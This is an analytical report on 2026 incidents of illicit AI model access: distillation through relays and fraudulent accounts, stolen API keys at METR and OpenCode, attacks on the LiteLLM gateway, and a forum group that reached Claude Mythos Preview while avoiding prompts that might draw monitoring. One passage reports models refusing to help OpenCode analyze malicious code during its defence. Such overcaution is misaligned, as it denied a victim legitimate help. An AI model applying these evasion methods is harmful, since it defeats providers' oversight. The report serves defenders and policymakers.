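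Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The saved exchanges gave Moonshot tasks from real users, which are harder to make up than test questions.

Customers who had chosen a Chinese company had their data sent to Anthropic, an American one. One user, who Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, asked what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi to analyze surveillance footage of a single person. DeepSeek forwarded a request that exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers that their requests were being forwarded. A relay normally hides the user from the provider, but here Anthropic could read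 sensitive details about users who may not have known it was involved.

The phone maker Xiaomi used its own model to answer customers, but later sent their saved sessions to Claude to produce training data. Many sessions came through routing services that are popular in the United States and Europe. These sessions contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of users. Their data passed through at least two companies before reaching Claude, and they had not agreed to deal with Claude or Anthropic.

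### Recognizing accounts that work together

In Anthropic's example of a typical distillation request, the sender asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request looks like ordinary work, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same skill, are suspicious. Repetition alone is weak evidence, since a company that uses Claude to process invoices also sends the same instructions thousands of times. But that company has little reason to spread the work over hundreds of accounts.

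A limit on each account is not enough to stop this copying, as Anthropic's September figures show. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which a simple limit could catch. But Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests came from 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. Any limit low enough to stop them would also stop ordinary customers. The provider has to look for what the accounts have in common, such as payment methods, timing or similar requests.

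The NSA, CISA and FBI published a list of warning signs on September 8 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, individual subscriptions that process as much as a large company would, use without idle periods, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, such as a programmer leaving an AI agent running all night, so the signs are more useful in combination.

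Anthropic now tries to connect suspicious accounts to an organization before banning them, instead of banning them one at a time, but a large customer can prepare for a mass ban too, as Alibaba did with its second pool. Anthropic has therefore tried to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Claude now summarizes its internal reasoning, and since Fable 5.1, new API accounts cannot alter the earlier parts of a conversation that led to that reasoning. Anthropic says Fable's stronger safeguards led Zhipu to give up on copying its cybersecurity skills and turn to an older Claude model and another American company's model.

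The agencies also recommend that providers consider subtly changing their answers to suspected distillers, or sending the requests to a weaker model without telling them. This avoids alerting the operator, who would otherwise switch accounts. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and not know why. The agencies ask providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but ordinary customers get no similar protection. If a relay mixes distillation with other traffic, all the users of an affected account could get the altered answers, and some would probably accuse the relay of swapping the model.

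### What outsiders can check

Anthropic said in February that it was making its evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. It published descriptions and totals but not the requests, internet addresses or account records behind them, so outsiders cannot confirm the counts or the attributions. There are good reasons to withhold this material, which could contain private data and would show distillers what to hide. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because the accused companies compete with it and it used the report to argue for US export controls on AI chips.

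Some Chinese developers have disclosed in papers that they train on American models' output. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. Such papers do not show that anyone used fraudulent accounts. Similarities between a Chinese model's answers and Claude's would not show it either, because the developer could have trained on public datasets of Claude's reasoning.

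The agencies' advisory partly supports Anthropic's accusations. In it, the agencies accuse six companies, five of which Anthropic had also accused; the sixth is StepFun. But this is not fully independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. Some details also look wrong. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run without an account.

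The two accounts also differ on Claude Fable 5. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted significant data from it to train Kimi K3. In the same month, Anthropic mentioned only one distillation case involving a Fable model, apparently Zhipu's abandoned attempt. The agencies may have had other information, but the difference is a reason for caution about the agencies' lists of which model trained which.

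DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment on the advisory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless in a September 9 statement, according to the translation in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of a double standard because American developers also distill Chinese models.

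The ministry is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate in itself. Anthropic objects to false identities, stolen payment cards and use that its terms forbid. A developer can download an open Chinese model and train on its output without any of these, so the comparison is weak unless the model's license forbids such training.

### Washington's response

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about distillation. According to Asia Times, he wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking to extract capabilities from American models. He acknowledged that the resulting models do not match the originals' full performance. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reported that the administration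 promised to help companies share information and detect distillation, and to work with them to hold those responsible accountable.

The memo had little force by itself. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from IAPS, a policy institute that favors government action, argued that the memo needed specific accountability mechanisms and further measures on access to advanced chips. Chips matter because a developer that has collected millions of answers still needs computing power to train a model on them.

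The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum on military use of AI that also called for protecting American models from distillation, as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported.

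In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a US register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods. He limited the threat to covert, large-scale distillation that amounts to intellectual-property theft. Distillation itself is not illegal, and breaking a provider's terms is not necessarily theft. The same month, US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

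On November 16, the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Distillation could weaken such controls because it lets a developer benefit from computing that an American company has paid for. A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The pressure seems to have had some effect, since Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organized collection begins.

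### A consumer market or a laboratory scheme

Qian argued in May that Anthropic and the White House had both misread the relay market by presenting relay accounts as something a few laboratories had designed to copy American models. In her view, the laboratories were only a small part of a market that also serves students, programmers and hobbyists.

The criticism fits the passages quoted from the White House memo better than it fits Anthropic's report. Anthropic had written that the laboratories bought access from commercial resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so that figure indicates the size of a reseller rather than how many accounts a laboratory needed. The same may be true of Kratsios's "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" if they also carried other people's requests.

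In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described two hacking groups that it links to China. One had tried to use a program that automatically registers premium AI accounts and cancels them right away. The other, which has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, pooled accounts from several AI developers. Google linked this activity to anonymity, free trials and avoiding bans, not to distillation.

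In April, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that used Claude, through Chinese relays, to play fake people on dating apps. The studio sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, more than ten times the total that Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek in February. Message volume is therefore not enough to tell a laboratory from another large customer. Qian is right that measures against the laboratories would leave most of the market's customers in place.

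Anthropic says one laboratory, MiniMax, set up its own relay through a shell company that did not disclose the connection. The relay sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic inferred that MiniMax wanted the users' conversations for training. The choice of models is weak evidence for this, because relay customers want those models most. The hidden ownership is stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not explain how it established the connection.

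Anthropic also reported that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, had bought records of people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Applications and routing services had saved the conversations and sold them. The sale of relay logs was a widespread but unverified claim when Qian wrote her article. Anthropic has now named a buyer, but it did not name the sellers or give a price, so the size of this trade is still unknown.

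If Anthropic is right about these two cases, the consumer market and the laboratories' campaigns are harder to separate than Qian suggested. A developer can collect training data from a relay's customers without writing prompts or opening accounts itself. Anthropic would see only the relay's accounts and varied, ordinary requests, without the repetition it looks for. Programmers paying for cheap access would not know who was buying their conversations.

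## Phishing, insecure devices and developer tools, 2026

Resellers who rely on stolen keys lose access when a victim disables a key, so thieves have to keep finding new ones. Many still come from published code and web pages. In 2026 thieves also took credentials from people who had just logged in, from infected laptops, and from software that stores keys for many users. Most of these victims had not published their credentials, and a stronger password would not have protected them.

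### Phishing for session tokens

Phishing means tricking someone into handing over a credential, often through a message that leads to a fake login page. A second factor, such as a code from a phone, protects the account if the thief gets only the password, but not if the thief has a session token, which takes the place of both the password and the second factor.

The group that Google tracks as UNC6993 stole access tokens through a fake portal for joining a community of language model users, according to Help Net Security. Victims logged in to the real service, which issued a token, and then pasted data containing the active token into the portal, presumably believing that this was part of signing up. The thieves then sent the token with their own requests, and the service accepted it.

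The usual advice to check a page's address before typing a password doesn't help much if the page never asks for one. Visitors may not have known that the data they pasted included a credential. The service receives a valid token and records no failed login attempts. An employer that owns the account may never hear of the portal.

A stolen token may expire within hours, but a thief can use it to create longer-lasting credentials, such as the extra API keys that UNC6993 tried to create. Other intruders in the cases Google studied set up extra accounts, one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. Logging the victim out ends the stolen session but leaves these keys and accounts in place, so the victim also has to find everything the thief created.

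Another method uses a fake login page that passes whatever the victim types to the real service. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* describes a group that the security company Proofpoint calls TA419. Its members wrote to AI policy specialists under the names of well-known people, and in February 2026 one posed as a senior Anthropic employee. The first message was a harmless invitation. Anyone who replied got a link to an imitation of Microsoft's OneDrive login page, which forwarded the password and second-factor code to Microsoft in real time. Microsoft then issued a session token, which the group kept. The page also ticked "Keep me signed in" so that the token would last longer.

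Proofpoint thinks TA419 wants intelligence about American AI policy, so this is not a case of stolen model access. But the technique would work against any service that accepts a code typed into a web page, and criminals can now rent it. Business Standard's *Is multi-factor authentication enough?* reports an FBI warning about Kali365, a kit for stealing Microsoft 365 tokens that appeared in April 2026 and costs about $250 a month. Its customers trick people into authorizing access to their accounts, then collect the tokens Microsoft issues. The kit doesn't target AI services, but a thief who can open an employee's mailbox can read any API key a colleague has emailed.

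### Infostealers

An infostealer is malware that copies saved logins and other secrets from an infected computer, which can include the session tokens that a browser stores. It often arrives inside something the victim chose to install. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes a Windows computer in Israel whose user had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV. The stolen data included a ChatGPT session.

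Infostealer operators sell the data stolen from each computer as a "log". Buyers use software that searches large numbers of logs for accounts at particular services, and at least one such program has a setting for AI services.

Chatbot accounts appeared in these logs soon after ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. In June 2023 the security company Group-IB reported finding saved ChatGPT logins from 101,134 infected devices in logs that criminals had traded over the previous year. Okta's study looked more closely at a much smaller batch of logs, from 5,871 computers, that a seller released for free on Telegram on August 2, 2026. The two studies differ too much in scope for their counts to show whether the problem has grown.

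Okta found 561 session tokens for Anthropic's services on 404 of the computers, or about 7%. Of these tokens, 164 had not reached their expiry date. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI. A thief can't read an encrypted token but may still be able to use it. Okta found only 24 working API keys, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, OpenRouter and Groq, which runs other developers' models. The number is probably low because most people who download pirated games have never created an API key.

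Okta concludes that most of the infected computers held AI-related tokens, but this depends on counting Google's tokens, which were on 4,144 of the computers (71%). A Google login opens Gemini, but it also opens Gmail and everything else in the account, so these people may never have used an AI model. Okta also counted session tokens as live if their expiry date had not passed, though some would have failed because the service had already ended the session. On the other hand, sellers give away old or less valuable logs to attract subscribers, so the logs they charge for may contain more working credentials.

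Infostealers now also target programmers. ITmedia reports that Google found newer versions of two infostealers, LUMMAC.V2 and ACRSTEALER, searching outside the browser for the settings files of AI tools. These files often contain paid API keys in plain text, because a coding agent needs a key to reach its model and pasting it into a file is the quickest way to supply it. Malware can steal the key even if the programmer never uploads the file to GitHub.

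Providers can sometimes detect the theft from activity on the account. According to Okta, some now log out affected users automatically and remove the payment card from the account to limit the damage. Employers may find the theft harder to detect, especially if the infected laptop belongs to a contractor or supplier.

A break-in at Vercel, a company that hosts websites, shows how far an infostealer infection may spread. Vercel disclosed the break-in on April 19, 2026, and its chief executive named Context.ai, a company whose product Vercel had used. The intruders obtained API keys. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said that another security firm, Hudson Rock, had evidence linking the Context.ai breach to an infostealer. One Vercel customer wrote on X that OpenAI had warned them about a leaked key on April 10, nine days before Vercel's announcement. Trend Micro notes that this report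 has a single source. If it is accurate, the customer first heard of the leak from OpenAI, which may not have known where the key came from.

### The stolen key at METR

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, sometimes before their developers release them. In a report published on August 31, METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier in the year. The first began in March, when a researcher ran AI agents on a server they had personally rented from Amazon. The researcher deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The server held an API key for the account METR used for publicly available models.

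The researcher had "vibe-coded" the app on the server, meaning that an AI wrote most of the code from plain-language instructions. The app had a "fail-open" flaw, so it let everyone in when its login check stopped working. It gave no warning, and the server stayed open to the public for several days.

METR suspects the attacker was looking for this kind of mistake. When a website gets an encryption certificate, the issuer normally records it in a public list. Anyone can search the list for new sites with names that suggest AI agents and check whether they are open. After finding METR's server, the attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. The attacker also added their own login credential to the server, which would have let them return even if the researcher had repaired the app.

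Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. The models' developer had given METR these credits for free, so METR did not lose $600,000, but the developer still supplied the computing. METR did not say publicly whether the attacker resold the access or what they asked the models to do.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

1. Its staff were used to heavy use and strange errors. METR's experiments consume huge numbers of tokens, and large tests of unreleased models often produce errors that wrongly suggest an account has reached its limit. Real warnings looked like the usual noise.
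2. Its internal usage dashboard did not show all staff the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding a limit, so many of them could not have seen that part of the evidence.
3. Nobody was paying. METR had no budget for these tokens that the thief could exhaust, and at the time it had no way to set a spending limit on keys of this kind.

METR was using free credits from the developer, so it did not get the bill that eventually alerts most victims of LLMjacking. The developer could see the traffic, but it had provided the credits because it expected heavy use, and it had no obvious way to distinguish theft from a large evaluation.

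METR eventually realized that the increase did not come from any evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server. It cut off the researcher's access, saved a copy of the server for investigators, replaced every credential on it, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the developer. METR's security consultant, Calif, made its own assessment and found nothing compromised beyond the one key.

### Why the key had less protection

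METR sorts its data and credentials into four levels of sensitivity.

| Level | Information | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts that METR has released | None listed |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | Keys to public models |
| Sensitive model access | Outputs from unreleased models, and models' hidden reasoning | Keys to unreleased models, to hidden reasoning, or to models without their usual safeguards |
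| Highly sensitive information | Developers' secrets, such as model designs, training methods and release dates | None listed |

METR uses strict internal barriers to limit the top two levels to staff who need the material. It makes the lower two easier to work with because barriers slow researchers down. The stolen key belonged to the second level, and the researcher had no access to higher levels.

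This is a reasonable way to protect secrets. Anyone can buy access to a public model, so a thief with METR's key learned nothing that an ordinary customer could not, but a key to an unreleased model would have given the thief access that was not for sale. METR also puts a public model in the third level if the developer has switched off its safeguards for testing, since it may answer requests that the ordinary version refuses.

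But the levels measure how much harm a leak of information would do, and a key can also be used to spend money. Losing a key without a spending limit can be costly even if the key reveals nothing. A stranger with the key could also act under METR's name, and the developer would first suspect METR of any misuse. METR's priorities were already visible in February, weeks before the theft, when its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) described a separate scale of six confidentiality levels and said the policy mainly addressed leaks in conversation and from its systems.

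METR had also passed a SOC 2 Type I audit, an outside assessment of whether security controls are well designed at a particular date. Such an audit does little to protect a key that an employee copies to a personal server. After the theft, METR clarified its rules on keeping its credentials on outside machines and added spending alerts where it could.

### The May attacks on METR

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced AI models. METR then watched them make heavy use of AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses. They tried passwords stolen from other sites, tried to obtain access tokens, scanned newly launched services and sent phishing messages to staff.

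An organization like METR is an attractive target because it may have access to unreleased models. To get that access otherwise, a thief would normally have to break into the developer, which probably has a much larger security team. METR could identify the people it trusted with such access, but the developer relied on METR to keep everyone else out.

Around the same time, a bug in the website where METR publishes transcripts of its tests allowed visitors querying its database to reach unpublished data. The database was supposed to hold only material from public models, but METR had accidentally included some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. METR took the query service offline and paid the researcher a reward.

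The attackers had tried the same service in passing. METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. It argues that to obtain sensitive transcripts, they would have had to find the bug, pick out the transcripts and download them without causing any error messages. That seems unlikely, but the conclusion is METR's own, and Infosecurity Magazine repeated it without adding independent evidence. Before publication, METR showed its report to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes at their request.

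After the warning, METR switched off nearly all its public services, including the faulty one, while it investigated. A few days later, still unaware of the bug, it turned that service back on. The attackers did not return to it. Even if they had found the bug, the database held transcripts and results, so they would have learned how some unreleased models behaved but not necessarily been able to use them. METR now runs its public websites separately from its internal systems, so a similar mistake should not expose private data.

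### Why gateways attract thieves

The thief in the METR case got one key to one account, whereas a gateway can hold an organization's keys to every AI provider it uses. Like a relay, it gives each programmer a key that works only there, and replaces it with the provider's key when it forwards a request. This improves security because few people see the provider's keys. The organization can also trace a request to a particular person and cut that person off without affecting anyone else. However, a single break-in can expose every key the gateway holds.

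LiteLLM is one of the most widely used gateways. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* puts its downloads at 97 million a month, although many such downloads come from automated systems, which may fetch the same package repeatedly. The code is open source, and programmers usually install it from the Python Package Index, a public library of Python software.

In March 2026 a group known as TeamPCP published malicious versions of LiteLLM on the index, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns*. In a supply-chain attack like this, the victim installs the attacker's code while trying to install legitimate software. Mercor, a contractor to AI developers, was among the companies affected. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers in this series of thefts tried to move from the AI software into the rest of the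 victim's network, for purposes that included ransomware and extortion. They could therefore profit from more than stolen model access.

TeamPCP also targeted the tools on programmers' computers. Notebookcheck reported in May that a malicious add-on for a popular code editor had led to the theft of about 3,800 of GitHub's internal code repositories. The campaign also hit OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The attackers mainly sought source code and programmers' credentials.

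A second malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on October 21. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarizes the project's own account of how it happened:

1. On May 27 somebody on the team uploaded a settings file to a public project. It contained the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service.
2. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.
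3. On October 10, 136 days after the upload, an attacker used the key to enter the service. It held a GitHub token belonging to the organization's owner, which gave the attacker control of all LiteLLM's code there.
4. The attacker then obtained similar tokens belonging to two engineers.
5. Publishing a new version had required approval from an account tied to a particular device. The team had relaxed the rule that week, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started it with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

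The two-person rule failed because GitHub could check that two valid tokens were used but could not detect that one person held both. The earlier rule would have been harder to get around because the attacker would also have needed the device.

The malicious version stayed on the index for an hour and 41 minutes and received about 49,000 downloads. Many of those downloads were likely automated, so the number of victims is probably smaller, though the attacker had also tampered with ready-made copies of LiteLLM that organizations download elsewhere. Microsoft found that starting Python on an affected computer could trigger the theft, even if the victim never ran LiteLLM. The malware also searched the gateway's database for stored provider keys. About four and a half hours later, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could reach, as the intruders in Sysdig's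 2024 case had done.

### Flaws in the gateway itself

Attackers can also break into a gateway that an organization installed from a clean copy. In its November report on LLMjacking, Google described an intruder who used a flaw in a victim's LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. Someone who uses an infostealer to take an ordinary key, such as one a programmer might keep on a laptop, should be able to use only the models its owner may use, and only until somebody disables the key. With administrator rights, the intruder can take over the whole organization's gateway.

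In June the American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were using a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway's feature for connecting models to outside tools. The feature let users test a connection before saving it, and the test ran a command supplied by the user. The gateway checked that the user had a valid key but not that they were an administrator, so anyone with a key could run commands on its server. Researchers at Horizon3.ai then showed that a second flaw, in software that LiteLLM depends on, let attackers do this without a key. Nobody had confirmed that attackers were combining the two flaws.

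In October the security company Check Point described two more flaws. One gave users with the lowest permissions control of the gateway's settings. The other let users send a request through the gateway to a server of their choice. The gateway still attached the real provider key, so an attacker could choose their own server and receive the key. Check Point said in TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* that a gateway's credentials give "direct, billable access to AI providers with no further authentication required". It described both flaws as well-understood kinds of error.

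LiteLLM's developers fixed these flaws in new versions, so organizations that never updated still had them. But organizations that automatically installed every new version might have received the malicious one on October 21.

### The OpenCode breach

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that can use models from several developers. Someone who runs it on their own computer keeps their own keys. The company behind OpenCode also runs Console, an online service where a team can store its provider keys and share access to the models. Console adds the stored key to each request, so team members don't need to see it.

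On the night of October 16, 2026, attackers entered an older system that the company behind OpenCode was shutting down. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* quotes the email the company sent affected customers the next morning, warning them that the attackers might have obtained their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. The company also told the providers. It has not explained how the attackers got in or how the old system stored the keys.

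OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users but did not say how many that was. If all of the roughly 13 million monthly OpenCode users its chief executive claimed in July had used Console, it would be 182,000 people. Most of those 13 million may never have used Console, so the real number could be far smaller.

Customers reported unauthorized charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* reproduces a post in which one developer described receiving alerts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before bedtime. Using three providers may protect a customer from an outage at one of them, but not from a breach of a single tool that holds the keys to all three. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, told Global Security Mag (2026) that such a break-in gives the attacker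 immediate access to the customer's accounts with several providers.

The reported losses were small compared with METR's. These customers paid for their usage, and at least some had alerts that went off the same night. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they believed the attackers had taken, and OpenAI worked with OpenCode to return the credits its customers had lost. The providers could act quickly because the company in the middle had told them about the theft. In METR's case, nobody knew about the theft for weeks.

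The attackers kept trying to get into OpenCode's systems for 48 hours, according to its co-founder Dax Raad. His team used AI agents in the defense, but some models refused to analyze the malicious code because it triggered their security filters. UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users* reports that OpenCode later got access to an OpenAI program for verified defenders, whose models are less likely to refuse such work. The filters exist to stop people from using AI for attacks, and OpenCode may have had no quick way to show during the emergency that it was the victim.

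OpenCode called the incident a "large scale distillation attack", which suggests that the thieves wanted answers for training another model, but it published no evidence for that description. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected that the word "distillation" now seemed to cover the theft of API keys and China's relay market, and that the connection with training was unclear. His doubt is reasonable, because stolen keys to three developers' models would be useful to either a company that wanted training data or a reseller with customers waiting, and both would use them heavily as soon as possible. The providers are in the best position to tell which it was, because they received the thieves' requests.

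## Contractor access to Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026, a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most restricted models. By their own account, they had help from someone with legitimate access, whereas the attackers in the OpenCode breach stole keys. One of the outsiders already had permission to use Anthropic's models for work. The model was not on general sale, so the main concern was who could use it rather than the cost.

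### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in widely used open-source software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the project had more than 40 members, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, and that Anthropic gave them $100 million in usage credits. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* also names Amazon, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia.

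Anthropic had said that Mythos could find critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. An attacker could use the same ability to break into systems. Anthropic wanted defenders to start first because they need time to write repairs and get them onto millions of machines.

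Some people doubted this explanation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". Jake Williams, a faculty member at the security research firm IANS, argued in the firm's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic was withholding Mythos from general sale more for lack of computing capacity than for security. Both reasons may have applied. According to Tech Brew (2026), Anthropic said it hoped to release models of this class eventually, though not this preview, which fits either explanation.

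### How the group says it got in

On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had used Mythos regularly since the day it was announced. Its sources were documents and one person who requested anonymity for fear of reprisal. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but it doesn't show how the group gained access.

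The group met in a channel on the chat service Discord, where members hunt for information about unreleased AI models, partly with bots that search GitHub and unsecured websites. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's story at length, and the source's account has four steps:

1. A data breach at Mercor, a company that helps AI developers train their models, revealed the format Anthropic uses for the online locations of its models.
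2. The group used this format to guess where Mythos was. It also used search tools that are common among security researchers.
3. One member had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software, through a company for which this person had done contract work evaluating the models.
4. With that access the group reached Mythos. It gave the model simple tasks, such as building websites, and avoided questions about cybersecurity so that Anthropic would be less likely to notice.

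If the source is right, the Mercor data helped the group find the model's name, and the member got the credential through work. The group needed both to use Mythos.

The member's permission may have covered Anthropic's models in general, including new ones the member hadn't been told about. One Slashdot commenter guessed that Anthropic had reused a broad permission for previews instead of creating one for Mythos. The group's claim to have access to many other unreleased Anthropic models fits this guess. But the contractor may instead have been supposed to test Mythos, in which case only the friends' use was unauthorized. Anthropic needed to fix its own system if the permission was too broad, but if the member misused proper access, the fault was in how the two companies supervised the contractor's staff.

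Bloomberg's phrase "online location" is also vague. It could mean a web address, as The Next Web interpreted it in *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, or the model name in a request. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security told eSecurity Planet (*Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*) that changing a model name was reportedly enough to gain access, but he was commenting as an outsider.

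### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits people to give feedback on AI models' work, so it holds personal information about its recruits and material from the developers that hire it. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes the breach of Mercor to the hacking group Lapsus$, which got in through TeamPCP's compromise of LiteLLM. The thieves allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including recruits' profiles. Several class-action lawsuits followed, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor.

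A company might reasonably protect the format of its model names less than its keys. The format is not a credential, and customers can already see part of the pattern in the public model names they use. The format helped the group because Anthropic had apparently put a restricted model at a predictable location, where someone with a valid credential could try it.

The group got a hint from the Mercor data but got in through the member's permission, so Tom's Hardware goes too far in concluding that the breach at Mercor caused a breach at Anthropic. Mercor was probably not the company that gave the member access, because Bloomberg withheld that company's name but named Mercor as the source of the leaked format.

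### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". A vendor environment is a set of systems that an outside company uses to work on a developer's models on the developer's behalf. Anthropic said that a small number of such companies help it develop models, and that it had found no breach beyond the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems. It did not confirm the group's account. It made these statements within about a day of the story, when its investigation could hardly have finished.

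| Statement | Who made it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a vendor environment | Anthropic | Confirmed |
| Anthropic had found no sign that the access reached its own systems | Anthropic | Confirmed as its finding at the time; it published no evidence |
| Outsiders used Mythos | The group | Screenshots and a live demonstration |
| The use began on April 7 | The group | The source's word and possibly the documents |
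| Data from Mercor helped the group guess the location | The group | The source's word |
| A member's contract work provided the access | The group | The source's word; fits Anthropic's mention of a vendor |
| The group avoided cybersecurity prompts | The group | The source's word; Anthropic could check this if it has the logs |
| The group could reach other unreleased models | The group | The source's word |
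| Members shared credentials | Commentators | A reading of Bloomberg's story |
| Changing a model name was enough | A commentator | A reading of Bloomberg's story |
| China already has access to Mythos | A commentator | None |

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum could get access, China must already have it. A capable intelligence service may well have tried, but a hobby group's success through one contractor is not evidence that China succeeded.

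Accounts differ on when the group gained access. Most follow Bloomberg in giving April 7, but eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* puts it a few days after the release. Doyle (2026), in *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model*, writes that the group made many attempts after the model's debut and also that it got in on the day of the announcement. Both can be true only if the attempts took no more than a few hours. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-written summary, gives April 20, the day before Bloomberg's story. The entry also covers US government agencies' use of Mythos, so the date may refer to that news.

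If April 7 is right, the group had the naming format and the member's permission almost as soon as Project Glasswing became public, and it used the model for two weeks before the story appeared. A later date would mean a shorter period of use and more time for someone at a partner company to have passed on the location.

Accounts also differ on whether the member handed over a key or password. In the passages that Slashdot quotes, Bloomberg says only that the group relied on access the member had through work. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* restates this as use of the member's access credentials. Tom's Hardware says the worker gave colleagues access to the model, and Jeff Brown of IANS lists "shared credentials" among the causes. The member might have given the others a key, set up a relay for them, or typed their requests for them. Anthropic's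 records would show the member's account in each case, though requests from several internet addresses would suggest a shared key.

### What has come out since

On April 23, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. By early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor the vendor appears to have published the result of the investigation or said when the group lost access.

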